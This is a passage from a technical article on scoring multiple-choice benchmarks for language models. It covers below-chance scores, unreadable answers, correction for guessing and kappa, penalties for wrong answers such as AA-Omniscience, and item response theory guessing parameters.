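Filtering a test with an AI model has a similar effect. After Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku 4.5 could usually answer correctly from the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest, again without seeing the questions. Its preference for certain answer letters would alone have earned it 24.7%. In most of the remaining items, the option Haiku favours is wrong, so models with similar preferences also lose a little. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 22.5%, while its own letter preferences would have earned it 23.7%. When developers build a hard benchmark by discarding the items an existing model gets right, that model and similar ones can therefore score below chance for reasons largely unrelated to their knowledge.

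Rewriting the wrong options can also push a model's score below chance. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, which are real law but don't answer the question asked. Without seeing the question, Sonnet 4.6 then scored 16.8% on 197 items, down from 38.6% and below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov calls the new version just as exploitable, because one could choose an option the model didn't. That seems too strong, since picking at random among the three options Sonnet rejected would succeed only about 28% of the time.

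### Answers that the marking program cannot read

A model can also score below chance because the marking program can't find an answer in the model's output. Six of the 26 models that Khatun and Brown tested gave mostly unusable output. Some listed all the options, sometimes explaining how each could be correct, and never chose one.

If a model gives readable answers to a fraction v of the questions and gets a fraction r of those right, and the scoring program marks everything else wrong, its score is v × r. On a test with four options per question, a random guesser that gives readable answers 80% of the time will score 20%. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 14.1% on GPQA Diamond, which is what a random guesser would score if it gave readable answers to 56% of the questions.

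Missing answers may have nothing to do with the model's knowledge of the subject. In one of Ovcharov's runs, DeepSeek R1 gave no readable answer letter on 18.0% of items when its output was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on only 1.5% when the limit was 4,096. Under the lower limit, it had been running out of space before it reached an answer. Of 71 missing answers from Pixtral Large, 67 were errors from an overloaded service that the testing software had recorded as empty replies.

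Whether a weak model appears to be above chance can depend on how testers score missing answers. With the questions visible, Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable letter on only 202 of 400 items, and 42.6% of those answers were correct. Counting the other items as wrong gives 21.5%. Giving each a quarter of a point, as Balepur and colleagues did with invalid answers in their 2024 experiments, gives about 34%. Hanna and Feng report accuracy both over all questions and over only readable answers.

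Even when every answer is readable, the test format can understate what a model knows. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares the lettered format, where the model chooses a letter, with the cloze format, which hides the options and scores the model on the probability it assigns to each answer's text. The 22 models tested averaged 34.4% on HellaSwag in the lettered format and 70.8% in the cloze format. On MMLU, however, the lettered format gave the higher average, 63.6% against 40.1%.

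### Measuring the effective floor

The effective floor is the score a given model would get on a given test, under the same marking rules, if it could not use the questions. Testers can estimate it by hiding the questions, shuffling the options and counting unreadable answers separately.

Ovcharov combined the first two steps by hiding the question and placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct answer at A is the share of the time it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. The four accuracies then add up to 100%, so they average 25% however strongly the model favours one letter. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D. Its four accuracies averaged 35.7%, so it was using clues in the options as well as favouring D. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which was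 not distinguishable from chance on 400 items.

Hiding the question makes the prompt unusual, and a weak model might react to that. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes an alternative that pairs each question with another question's options, so the prompt keeps its usual form. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance. The same paper includes a baseline that uses no language model and always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 medical questions, where chance was 25.0%.

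The third step can reverse a conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.5% on Ovcharov's exam when unreadable answers counted as wrong, which looks worse than guessing. But it gave readable answers to only 50.5% of the items, and when the questions were removed, 29.2% of its readable answers were right. Its effective floor was therefore about 0.505 × 29.2%, or 14.7%. With the questions, 42.6% of its readable answers were right, about four standard errors above 29.2%, so it knew some law.

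The effective floor can also be above 25%, which makes a binomial test harder to pass. On a 198-item test, raising the floor from 25% to 29% raises the pass mark from 61 correct answers to about 69. The floor is an estimate with sampling error, so it is best to measure it on the same items as the score.

For strong models, the options-only score is a less reliable guide to the floor, because reconstructing a hidden question takes knowledge of the subject. The score also varies greatly between models. On the filtered Ukrainian items, it was 23.9% for Ministral 8B and 51.5% for GPT-5.6, so a single chance level, or a single guessing parameter for each item, can't describe both models.

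## Can chance be subtracted from a score?

The same percentage means different things on tests with different chance levels. The usual remedy is to subtract the chance level and stretch what remains back to a full scale. The formula for this follows from the know-or-guess assumption. If each item has C options, the accuracy p of a model that knows a share k of the items is

p = k + (1 − k)/C

and solving for k gives

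k = (p − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

The fraction divides how far the score is above chance by how far a perfect score is above chance. A score at chance level becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3's score drops from 43.9% to 25.2%, and the 13-billion-parameter version's drops from 26.0% to 1.3%.

### The same formula in exams and in kappa

Examiners used an equivalent rule long before anyone tested language models. Şenel and colleagues (2015) trace it to Thurstone in 1919 and Holzinger in 1924. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module on educational measurement, gives it as

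score = R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Blanks count as neither. On a four-option test, a blind guesser gets about one item right for every three wrong, so the rule treats three wrong answers as the sign of one lucky right answer and takes that point away. Someone who guesses at all 40 items of such a test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

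If nobody leaves a blank, the share of wrong answers is 1 − p and the score per item is p − (1 − p)/(C − 1). This simplifies to (Cp − 1)/(C − 1), which is the chance correction with its numerator and denominator multiplied by C.

Cohen's kappa has the same form. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

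To apply kappa to a multiple-choice test, we can treat the model and the answer key as the two raters. Observed agreement is then the model's accuracy. Chance agreement is the accuracy we would expect if the model chose each letter as often as it does now, but regardless of the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the C letters, chance agreement is 1/C and kappa equals the chance-corrected score.

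The ordinary correction for guessing and kappa can differ a good deal when the correct answers aren't spread evenly across the letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the Ukrainian judges' exam without seeing the questions, and its habit of favouring "A" would alone have earned 28.7%. The ordinary correction gives 5.6%, while kappa gives 0.7%, which better describes a model that mostly answered "A". The drawback of kappa is that two models with the same accuracy can have different kappas.

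### Where AI researchers use the correction

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022, reports scores on a scale where 0 usually stands for chance and 100 for very good performance. DCLM, a 2024 project for comparing sets of training data, has a core score that averages accuracy on 22 tasks, after rescaling each so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Epoch AI also corrects some multiple-choice scores for chance.

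Hugging Face adopted the correction for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why. MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro seemed the two hardest benchmarks by average raw score. But guessing earns a higher score on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, so models could know less on GPQA and still score higher. After the correction, GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro as one of the two hardest, and most models scored close to zero on it.

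### How the correction can reverse an average

Correcting for chance can't change the ranking on a single test where every item has the same number of options, because it shifts and rescales all scores in the same way. It can change a ranking based on average scores over several tests. In this example, model A is better on a two-option test and model B is better on a ten-option test.

| | Two-option test | Ten-option test | Mean |
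|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Model B, raw | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| Model A, corrected | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Model B, corrected | 20% | 36% | 28% |

Model A leads model B by 10 points on the two-option test, and B leads A by 12 on the ten-option test, so B has the higher raw mean. The correction multiplies each raw point by 1/(1 − 1/C), where C is the number of answer options. This factor is 2 for the two-option test and 1.11 for the ten-option test. A's lead becomes 20 points and B's becomes about 13, so A has the higher corrected mean. Hugging Face describes the correction as changing the weight of each benchmark.

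Averaging the estimated share of items known on each test seems a better default than averaging raw scores. A raw mean gives less weight to knowledge on tests that are easier to guess on, which is an odd way to weight them. Still, neither mean is correct in any absolute sense, because there is no fixed standard for comparing a known answer on one test with a known answer on another.

### More noise, and a bias from removing negative scores

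The correction magnifies random error by the same factor as real differences in knowledge. On GPQA Diamond's 198 items, it raises the standard error for a blind guesser from 3.1 points to 4.1. A model needs 61 correct answers to pass the binomial test, which is a corrected score of 7.7%. A model with a corrected score of 5% or 6% may therefore be guessing blindly, even though its score looks clearly above zero.

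On one test this does no harm, since the gaps between models grow too. When scores are averaged across tests, it gives the most weight to the tests with the fewest options, where luck matters most. If both tests in the example above had 200 items, neither model's lead would be good evidence of a difference, because A's corrected lead of 3.3 points would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, and B's raw lead of one point would have a standard error of about 3.4.

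About half of all blind guessers score below chance, and the correction gives them negative scores. Many people find a negative share of known items absurd and replace it with zero. In the forum thread *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 asked how Hugging Face computes its corrected scores, and the leaderboard's staff replied that any raw score below chance becomes 0.

Clipping negative corrected scores to zero biases the average upward, because it raises unlucky scores that fall below zero but leaves lucky ones unchanged. A blind guesser's average after clipping is about 0.4 times the standard error of the corrected score, or 1.6 points on 198 four-option items. Clipping also shrinks the differences between weak models. A model that can solve 2% of the items and guesses the rest would average 2.9 points instead of 2, so its lead over the blind guesser would shrink from 2 points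 to about 1.2.

Averaging over more tests doesn't remove the bias, because clipping sets negative scores to zero and they no longer cancel out a guesser's positive ones. The leaderboard increases the bias by clipping each part of a benchmark separately. MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, has parts with two, five and three options. If each part had 250 items, a guesser would average about 1.9 points when each part is clipped and 1.1 when only the average of the parts is clipped.

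Clipping, which sets negative corrected scores to 0, can change which model ranks first. To support correcting for chance, Hugging Face gives an example in which model A scores 0 on a test without options and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw mean, 26 to 25, but Hugging Face argues that B should lead because 52 and 40 are both close to guessing. Correcting for chance turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, which widens A's lead to 2 against −5. B leads, 5 to 2, only after the −20 is clipped to 0.

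A score of 40% on a two-option test could well be bad luck if the test has 50 items. On 500 items, it would be more than four standard errors below chance, and something other than luck must have lowered it. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3's 14.1% on GPQA Diamond becomes −14.5% after correction for guessing. A share of known items can't be negative, so this score is a sign that the know-or-guess assumption has failed. Replacing it with zero would hide the failure, so it is better to keep negative scores, at least until after averaging.

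### When the chance level is wrong

The correction requires the true value of C, which can differ from the advertised one. ekurtic pointed out in the forum thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% of MMLU-Pro's questions have ten options and the rest have three to nine. The leaderboard subtracted 10% for every question. Depending on how many options the shorter questions have, the true chance level could be between 10.2% and 14.0%, which would give a blind guesser a corrected score of 0.2 to 4.4 points. The staff agreed that the baseline did not fit every question, but later closed the thread for inactivity.

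recojt, in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, found a larger discrepancy. The leaderboard's documentation gave a chance level of 50% for one part of MuSR, whereas the staff said they used 20%, on the assumption of five options per item. The items actually have between two and five. A model with 45% on this part would get 0 under the first baseline and 31 under the second.

A simple method in Frary's module corrects each item for guessing separately. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(C − 1) points, where C is the number of options on that item. A wrong answer therefore loses half a point on a three-option item and a ninth of a point on a ten-option item. The test score is the average over all items.

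### Partial knowledge

Even with the right C, partial knowledge pushes the corrected score above the share of items the test taker knows. Frary gives the example of an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7, as if the examinee knew 11% of the answers. If the examinee can rule out two wrong options on each of 24 five-option items, the average corrected score is 4, or 17%. Tempting wrong answers can push the corrected score below the share of items known.

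Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. The corrected score does not estimate what the same person would get on a fill-in-the-blank test, partly because people can recognise answers they could not produce. The correction also does not remove the effect of luck, since a lucky guesser stays just as far ahead of an unlucky one. It is safer to read a corrected score of 20% as "a fifth of the way from chance to perfect" than as "knows a fifth of the answers".

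### What changes when test takers can decline to answer

So far, we have assumed that every model answers every item. If test takers can leave blanks, the old examination rule not only rescales the score but also affects whether they should guess. On a four-option item, a blind guess gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, so on average it gains nothing. Someone who can rule out one option gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing.

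Examiners can get the same ranking without subtracting anything by awarding 1/C of a point for each blank on a test with C options per question. Giving a quarter of a point for each unreadable answer on a four-option test has the same effect. Doing this for Llama 3.1 8B on the Ukrainian exam, with the questions visible, raises the corrected score from −4.7% to 11.8%.

Allowing blanks is useful mainly because it removes the noise from guessing. Suppose a model can answer 10% of the questions on a four-option test without guessing. If it guesses on the rest, the standard error of its corrected score on 198 questions is 4.4 points. If it leaves the rest blank, the standard error is 2.1 points, and matching this with forced guessing would take more than four times as many questions. But the gain depends on whether the model can identify the questions it would have to guess on, and whether it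 then leaves them blank.

### The long dispute in human testing

Specialists in human testing have disagreed about those two conditions for decades. Early instructions told examinees not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that people who ignored this instruction tended to score higher than equally able people who obeyed it, because their guesses often drew on partial knowledge. According to Frary, almost all later instructions encouraged examinees to guess when they could rule out at least one option.

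Researchers disagree mainly about whether people can tell when they would only be guessing. In 1975 Frederic Lord proved that if examinees would only have guessed blindly on the items they leave blank, the penalised score is the better estimate of ability. Several researchers then tested how well people do when they go back and answer those items. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that examinees did better than chance, and that the points they had lost by leaving items blank were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader, using large samples, concluded in 1984 that the answers would be right no more often than chance. Two years later Albanese reanalysed their data and found that examinees did better than chance in one phase of the study.

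If Cross and Frary are right, a score that penalizes wrong answers partly measures timidity. Frary adds that the penalty can also reward timidity, since someone with a false belief about an item scores better by leaving it blank. Wright (1988), in *Some Comments About Guessing*, also stresses that people differ in how much they guess, and that only a small proportion guess a lot.

*Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* supports penalties for wrong answers. In its simulations, the best penalty is relatively high, because the harm to cautious students is small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevents. This held for students with partial knowledge and for tests with a pass mark. However, the simulated students respond to the penalty in the way that serves them best, and opponents of penalties doubt that real examinees do.

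### The argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In AI, arguments for penalising wrong answers have mostly concerned how models behave, rather than noise in their scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods confidently in part because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that says "I don't know" when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

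They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated target t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability r of being right, its expected score is

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when r is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The old examination rule fits the same formula. Its penalty of 1/(C − 1) corresponds to a target of 1/C, so on a four-option test it favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Kalai and colleagues' higher targets therefore go well beyond correcting for chance, and discourage many guesses that are better than blind.

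One proposal is to state a confidence target in the instructions of existing benchmarks, because a model can't choose well whether to answer if it doesn't know the penalty for being wrong. Human exams that penalize wrong answers, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also announced the penalty in advance.

Models don't reliably mark their guesses without being asked. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedging, such as an expression of doubt, in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging was a sign of error, but not a reliable one. The models were not told of any penalty for wrong answers, and such a warning might have changed how they answered.

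### AA-Omniscience

The best-known AI benchmark that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero. The questions have no answer options, so a blind guess is almost never right, and the penalty is not a correction for chance. Scores range from −100 to 100. When the benchmark appeared, the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

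Models improved greatly within a year. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* then listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, then

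score = a − h(1 − a)

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it got 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Fable ranked below Carbon despite answering more questions correctly, but the same answers would have put it ahead if the penalty for each wrong answer had been less than about half a point. By mid-November newer models led on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

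A change in how often a model guesses can also look like a large gain in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this drop drove its large gain on the benchmark. For a model with a constant accuracy of 60%, the same drop would raise the score from 23 to 40.

### Should weak models face penalties?

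The best argument for penalties is that they suit weak models on hard tests. Frary considers them inappropriate for most classroom tests, where few students know nothing at all about many of the items, but possibly desirable on very difficult tests where many people can't rule out even one option. A small model on GPQA Diamond is in that position. If it declined to answer whenever it had no idea, lucky guesses would no longer obscure its few real successes.

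But Frary also warns that some examinees may not understand instructions about when to guess, and this is a bigger problem with small models. Some can't reliably give a letter when asked for one. A model without post-training may never decline to answer. A penalty for wrong answers would then rank weak models largely by how their developers trained them to respond to uncertainty.

This matters more for weaker models, because a model that answers no questions scores zero and many models that try score less. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten or tied all but three of the models tested. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page for the earlier version of *AA-Omniscience* showed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. If such a model knew 3% of the answers and gave wrong answers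 to 1% of the other questions, it would score about 2. A model that knew five times as much, 15%, but gave wrong answers to half of the rest would score about −28.

Splitting the score into parts doesn't fully solve this if the parts are then added together. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points, while one that answered everything and got 30% right would earn 3.

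That may be a sensible result for someone choosing a model to rely on, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. To place weak models on a scale of ability, it is better to require an answer to every item, correct for chance and keep the negative scores. If a test lets models decline, testers can publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can calculate the score under any penalty they prefer.

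## How does item response theory model guessing, and does it work for AI models?

Chance correction works on the score of a whole test. Item response theory builds guessing into the curve of each item. The statistician Allan Birnbaum published the standard version, the three-parameter model, in 1968:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

If L stands for the two-parameter curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))), the formula becomes P = c + (1 − c)L. This is the know-or-guess formula again, with L as the chance that the test taker can answer the item without guessing. Here, though, L depends on the difference between the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

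The guessing parameter c is the success rate of a test taker of very low ability, which is the bottom of the curve. Some versions add a fourth parameter that sets an upper limit below 100%. The discrimination a still controls how steeply the curve rises, but the curve now runs only from c to 100%, which makes it less steep. With a at 1 and c at 25%, the success rate climbs by at most about 19 points per logit, compared with 25 when c is 0.

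A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty now has a better than even chance of answering it correctly. L is 50% at that point, so P is (1 + c)/2, halfway between the floor and 100%. That is 62.5% on a four-option item and 75% on a two-option item.

### How much information guessing removes

An item is useful for measuring ability if the chance of a right answer changes quickly with ability and the answers are not too noisy. Statisticians combine the two in a quantity called information:

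information = (slope of the curve)² / (P(1 − P))

The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. For the two-parameter model, the formula reduces to a²L(1 − L). For the three-parameter model, it becomes

a²L(1 − L) × (P − c)/P

so guessing leaves only a share (P − c)/P of the information that the item would otherwise give. The share is large for strong test takers and tiny for weak ones. The table gives it for a = 1 and c = 0.25, with the number of equally hard items needed for a standard error of half a logit.

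| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | P without guessing | P with guessing | Share of information left | Items needed without guessing | Items needed with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 60% | 16 | 27 |
| −1 | 27% | 45% | 45% | 20 | 46 |
| −2 | 12% | 34% | 26% | 38 | 145 |
| −3 | 5% | 29% | 12% | 89 | 711 |
| −4 | 2% | 26% | 5% | 226 | about 4,400 |

When a test taker's ability is far below an item's difficulty, each further logit of distance divides the information the item provides by about 2.7 if guessing is impossible, but by nearly the square of that, 7.4, if the test taker can guess. Adding answer options reduces the information lost to guessing. With ten options instead of four, an item keeps 52% of the information it would provide without guessing when ability is two logits below its difficulty, and 30% when ability is three logits below.

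Guessing also changes how much each right answer should count. In the Rasch model, everyone who gets 5 out of 10 items right receives the same ability estimate, whichever 5 they got right. In the three-parameter model, a right answer has a weight of aL/P. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, a test taker with an ability of 0 gets a weight of 0.8 for a right answer on an item of difficulty 0. A right answer on an item of difficulty 3 gets only 0.17, because it was probably a lucky guess.

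Linacre (2002), in *Dichotomous Quasi-Rasch Model with Guessing*, calls it a paradox that, of two people with the same number of right answers, the one who succeeded on the easier items gets the higher ability estimate. This seems less strange given that the first person failed the harder items, which a weak test taker was likely to fail anyway, while the other person failed items that should have been easy.

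### The same averages as chance correction, with different noise

Rearranging the three-parameter formula gives

(P − c)/(1 − c) = L

The left side is the chance correction. Correcting each score for chance and then fitting a two-parameter curve therefore predicts the same average scores as fitting a three-parameter curve to the raw answers with c fixed at the chance level.

The two methods assume different amounts of noise. A two-parameter analysis treats the corrected score as the success rate on items that nobody can guess, with a variance of L(1 − L) per item. The true variance is larger by a factor of P/(P − c), which is the inverse of the share of information that remains after guessing.

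A model three logits below the difficulty of 198 equally hard four-option items should have an average corrected score of 4.7%. The two-parameter analysis would give that score a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, when the correct value is 4.3. In logits, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.33 instead of 0.95. The model's raw score will also fall below 25% about 13% of the time, which makes its corrected score negative. A negative score has no logit, so someone using the first method has to drop it or replace it with a small positive number.

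The three-parameter model can be fitted to a raw score below chance without adjusting the score first, but that score alone doesn't give a finite ability estimate. All sufficiently low abilities fit about equally well, as they do for a score of zero on a test without answer options, so a finite estimate requires a prior. The method does get the size of the uncertainty right, which is a good reason to prefer it for weak AI models over correcting scores for guessing before fitting.

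### Why the guessing parameter is hard to estimate

All this assumes that c is known. Birnbaum's model allows a different c for each item, and most of the problems come from estimating these values from the answers.

Only test takers far below an item's difficulty show the value of c, the bottom of its curve. If 300 people all guess on a four-option item, their success rate estimates c with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. But most groups contain few such people. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, only about one test taker in 740 is three or more logits below an item of average difficulty. For an item two logits harder than average, about one in six is that far below. So a test can estimate c fairly well for its hardest items but hardly at all for the rest.

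Without those weak test takers, changes in difficulty and discrimination can offset a change in c. The table shows two curves with very different floors.

| Ability | Success rate with c = 0.25, a = 1, difficulty = 0 | Success rate with c = 0, a = 0.84, difficulty = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26% | 6% |
| −2 | 34% | 25% |
| −1 | 45% | 44% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 64% |
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 91% | 91% |
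| 3 | 96% | 96% |

The curves are never more than two points apart between −1 and 3. An analyst whose test takers all fall in that range would need a very large sample to tell which curve is right, and could easily report an item as 0.7 logits easier than it is. Choosing the wrong curve hardly matters for those test takers, but it matters a great deal for a weak model that someone later places on the same scale, because the curves differ by 20 points at −4.

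### Different parameters, identical data

A larger sample would eventually separate those two curves, but in some cases no sample can separate two sets of parameter values, because they predict exactly the same data. Statisticians then say that the model's parameters are not identified.

Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that this happens when all items have the same discrimination. With a = 1, let t be exp(ability) and d be exp(difficulty). The three-parameter formula then becomes

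P = (t + cd) / (t + d)

If we add a constant s to t for every test taker and subtract s from both cd and d for every item, the top and bottom of the fraction stay the same, and so does every success rate. But the abilities, difficulties and guessing parameters all change.

With s = 0.25, an item with difficulty 0 and c = 25% becomes one with difficulty −0.29 and c = 0. For an item with difficulty 2 and c = 25%, c falls only to 22%. A test taker's ability of −3 becomes −1.2. Under both descriptions, that person has a 28.6% chance of answering the first item correctly, so no answers could show which description is correct.

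Maris and Bechger illustrate the consequences with two imaginary analysts, George and Frederick. Both have test data with fewer very low scores than a Rasch model predicts when abilities follow a bell curve. George concludes that the weakest students never took the test, and fits a Rasch model with the low end of the ability distribution cut off. Frederick concludes that students guessed, and fits a three-parameter model with a full bell curve. Both models fit the data perfectly and give each student the same chance of answering each item correctly, even though only Frederick's includes guessing.

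Maris and Bechger admit that the example is contrived, and defenders of the three-parameter model can reply that discriminations are never exactly equal. But if they are nearly equal, the best-fitting values may exist and still be very hard to find. George's explanation could also apply to AI, where researchers often leave the weakest models out of their data. To avoid the problem, Maris and Bechger suggest letting test takers say that they don't know.

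In *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013) proved that if all items have equal discrimination and each ability is treated as a separate unknown, fixing one item's difficulty and one guessing parameter at zero is enough to make the parameters identifiable. A test could meet the guessing condition by including an item whose answer the test taker must produce, provided that it measures the same ability as the others.

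The result is worse when discriminations are unequal. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2014) proved that the data do not identify the item parameters when each ability is a separate unknown, and that no consistent and unbiased estimates of them exist. An erratum (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2015) corrects one condition of the theorem and states that the abilities, at least, are identified if one item has a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a guessing parameter of 0.

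Most software avoids this version of the problem by assuming that abilities come from some distribution, usually a bell curve. This assumption adds information, but George and Frederick disagreed about it. *The Use of an Identifiability-Based Strategy for the Interpretation of Parameters* shows that, when discriminations are equal, the assumption also changes the usual interpretation of the guessing parameter, c.

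### Fixing, restricting or sharing c

The simplest remedy is to set c to one over the number of options instead of estimating it, which makes the rest of the curve much easier to estimate. Linacre recommends treating c as a constant and notes that many supposedly three-parameter analyses already do.

Fixing c at 25% causes an error whenever the real floor is different. On the unfiltered Ukrainian judges' exam, Ministral 8B would have scored about 34% from the options alone. After chance correction, that score becomes 12%, which corresponds to an ability about two logits below the difficulty of the items (if they are equally hard and a is 1). A model that used only clues in the options would be assigned that ability, however little law it knew. If the real floor is below 25%, because of tempting wrong options or unreadable answers, the formula cannot predict scores that low.

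Putting a prior on the guessing parameter is a compromise between fixing it and estimating it freely. Sideridis and Alghamdi describe a prior centred on one over the number of options as standard practice, and give 20% to 30% as an example range for four-option items. Bürkner (2019), in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*, also notes that priors can help identify models with a guessing parameter.

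A prior on the guessing parameter works like extra test takers. One common choice for a four-option item, a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 15, has the same effect as adding 20 guessers, 5 of whom were right. If the real data contain five guessers and three were right, the estimate is 8 out of 25, or 32%, rather than 60%. For an easy item that nobody guesses on, the estimate is the prior's 25%, so a reader who sees a column of guessing parameters all near 25% can't tell whether they came from the data or the prior.

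The third remedy is to estimate one c for all items with the same number of options. The hard items then provide the information about c that the easy ones lack. This seems sensible if the options are shuffled and similar in quality, but it hides real differences between items. Waller's procedure instead leaves out a test taker's answers to items that are far too hard for them.

### Guessing that depends on the test taker

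The three-parameter model assumes that every test taker has the same floor on a given item, however the analyst chooses c. Some psychometricians have dropped this assumption.

In the model of ability-based guessing by Zhu, Wang and Tao that Sideridis and Alghamdi describe, the success rate of a guess is

g = 1/C + (1 − 1/C)L

where C is the number of options. With four options, someone far below the item's difficulty guesses correctly 25% of the time and someone whose ability matches it 62.5% of the time. *A Two-Parameter IRT Model With Ability-Based Guessing* (2025) extends an earlier model of this kind, with equal discriminations, to items whose discriminations differ.

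Sideridis and Alghamdi go further and give each person a separate guessing rate, unrelated to ability. They simulated tests of 6 to 40 items with 100 to 1,000 people, and their model predicted the answers better than the three-parameter model in every condition. This is weak evidence, because they generated the answers with person-specific guessing. Their formula also centres the guessing rate on 50%, which would suit a two-option test but is far too high for a four-option one.

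Still, estimating a separate guessing floor for each test-taker may work better for AI models than for people. It requires many answers to items that are much too hard, which few people would sit through but a language model will answer. A weak model's guessing rate can be estimated from 1,000 such items with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The differences between models' floors are also large, as the options-only scores on the Ukrainian exam showed.

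### Two or three parameters for thousands of models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison covered here. They took the answers that open models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave on five benchmarks, and estimated the item parameters from 90% of the models (3,467 to 4,680, depending on the benchmark). They then gave the remaining models an adaptive test. After each answer, the program updated the model's ability estimate and chose the next item at random from the five most informative ones. The test ended once the model had answered at least 30 items and the standard error was below a set limit.

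Li and colleagues ran the whole procedure with three parameters and again with two. The table shows how well each version predicted a model's raw accuracy on the full benchmark when the limit on the standard error was loosest.

| Benchmark | Average items used, three parameters | Average items used, two parameters | Mean error in points, three parameters | Mean error in points, two parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
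| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 30 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| ARC (school science) | 30 | 33 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 30 | 30 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 31 | 31 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 32 | 51 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The guessing parameter made no difference on GSM8K, as expected, because the model has to work out a number. It should help on TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag, where models choose among options, and it cut the error there by 40% or more. The WinoGrande result is puzzling because guessing should matter most when each item has only two options. Yet the two-parameter version, which leaves out guessing, did better there, perhaps partly because its tests were longer.

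Li and colleagues also compared each adaptive estimate of ability with an estimate from all the items. With the strictest limit on the standard error, the three-parameter version had the smaller error on TruthfulQA (0.064 against 0.078). The two-parameter version had the smaller error on the other four benchmarks, but its tests were much longer. On WinoGrande, it used 198 items on average, compared with 70 for the three-parameter version. They conclude that the guessing parameter is optional.

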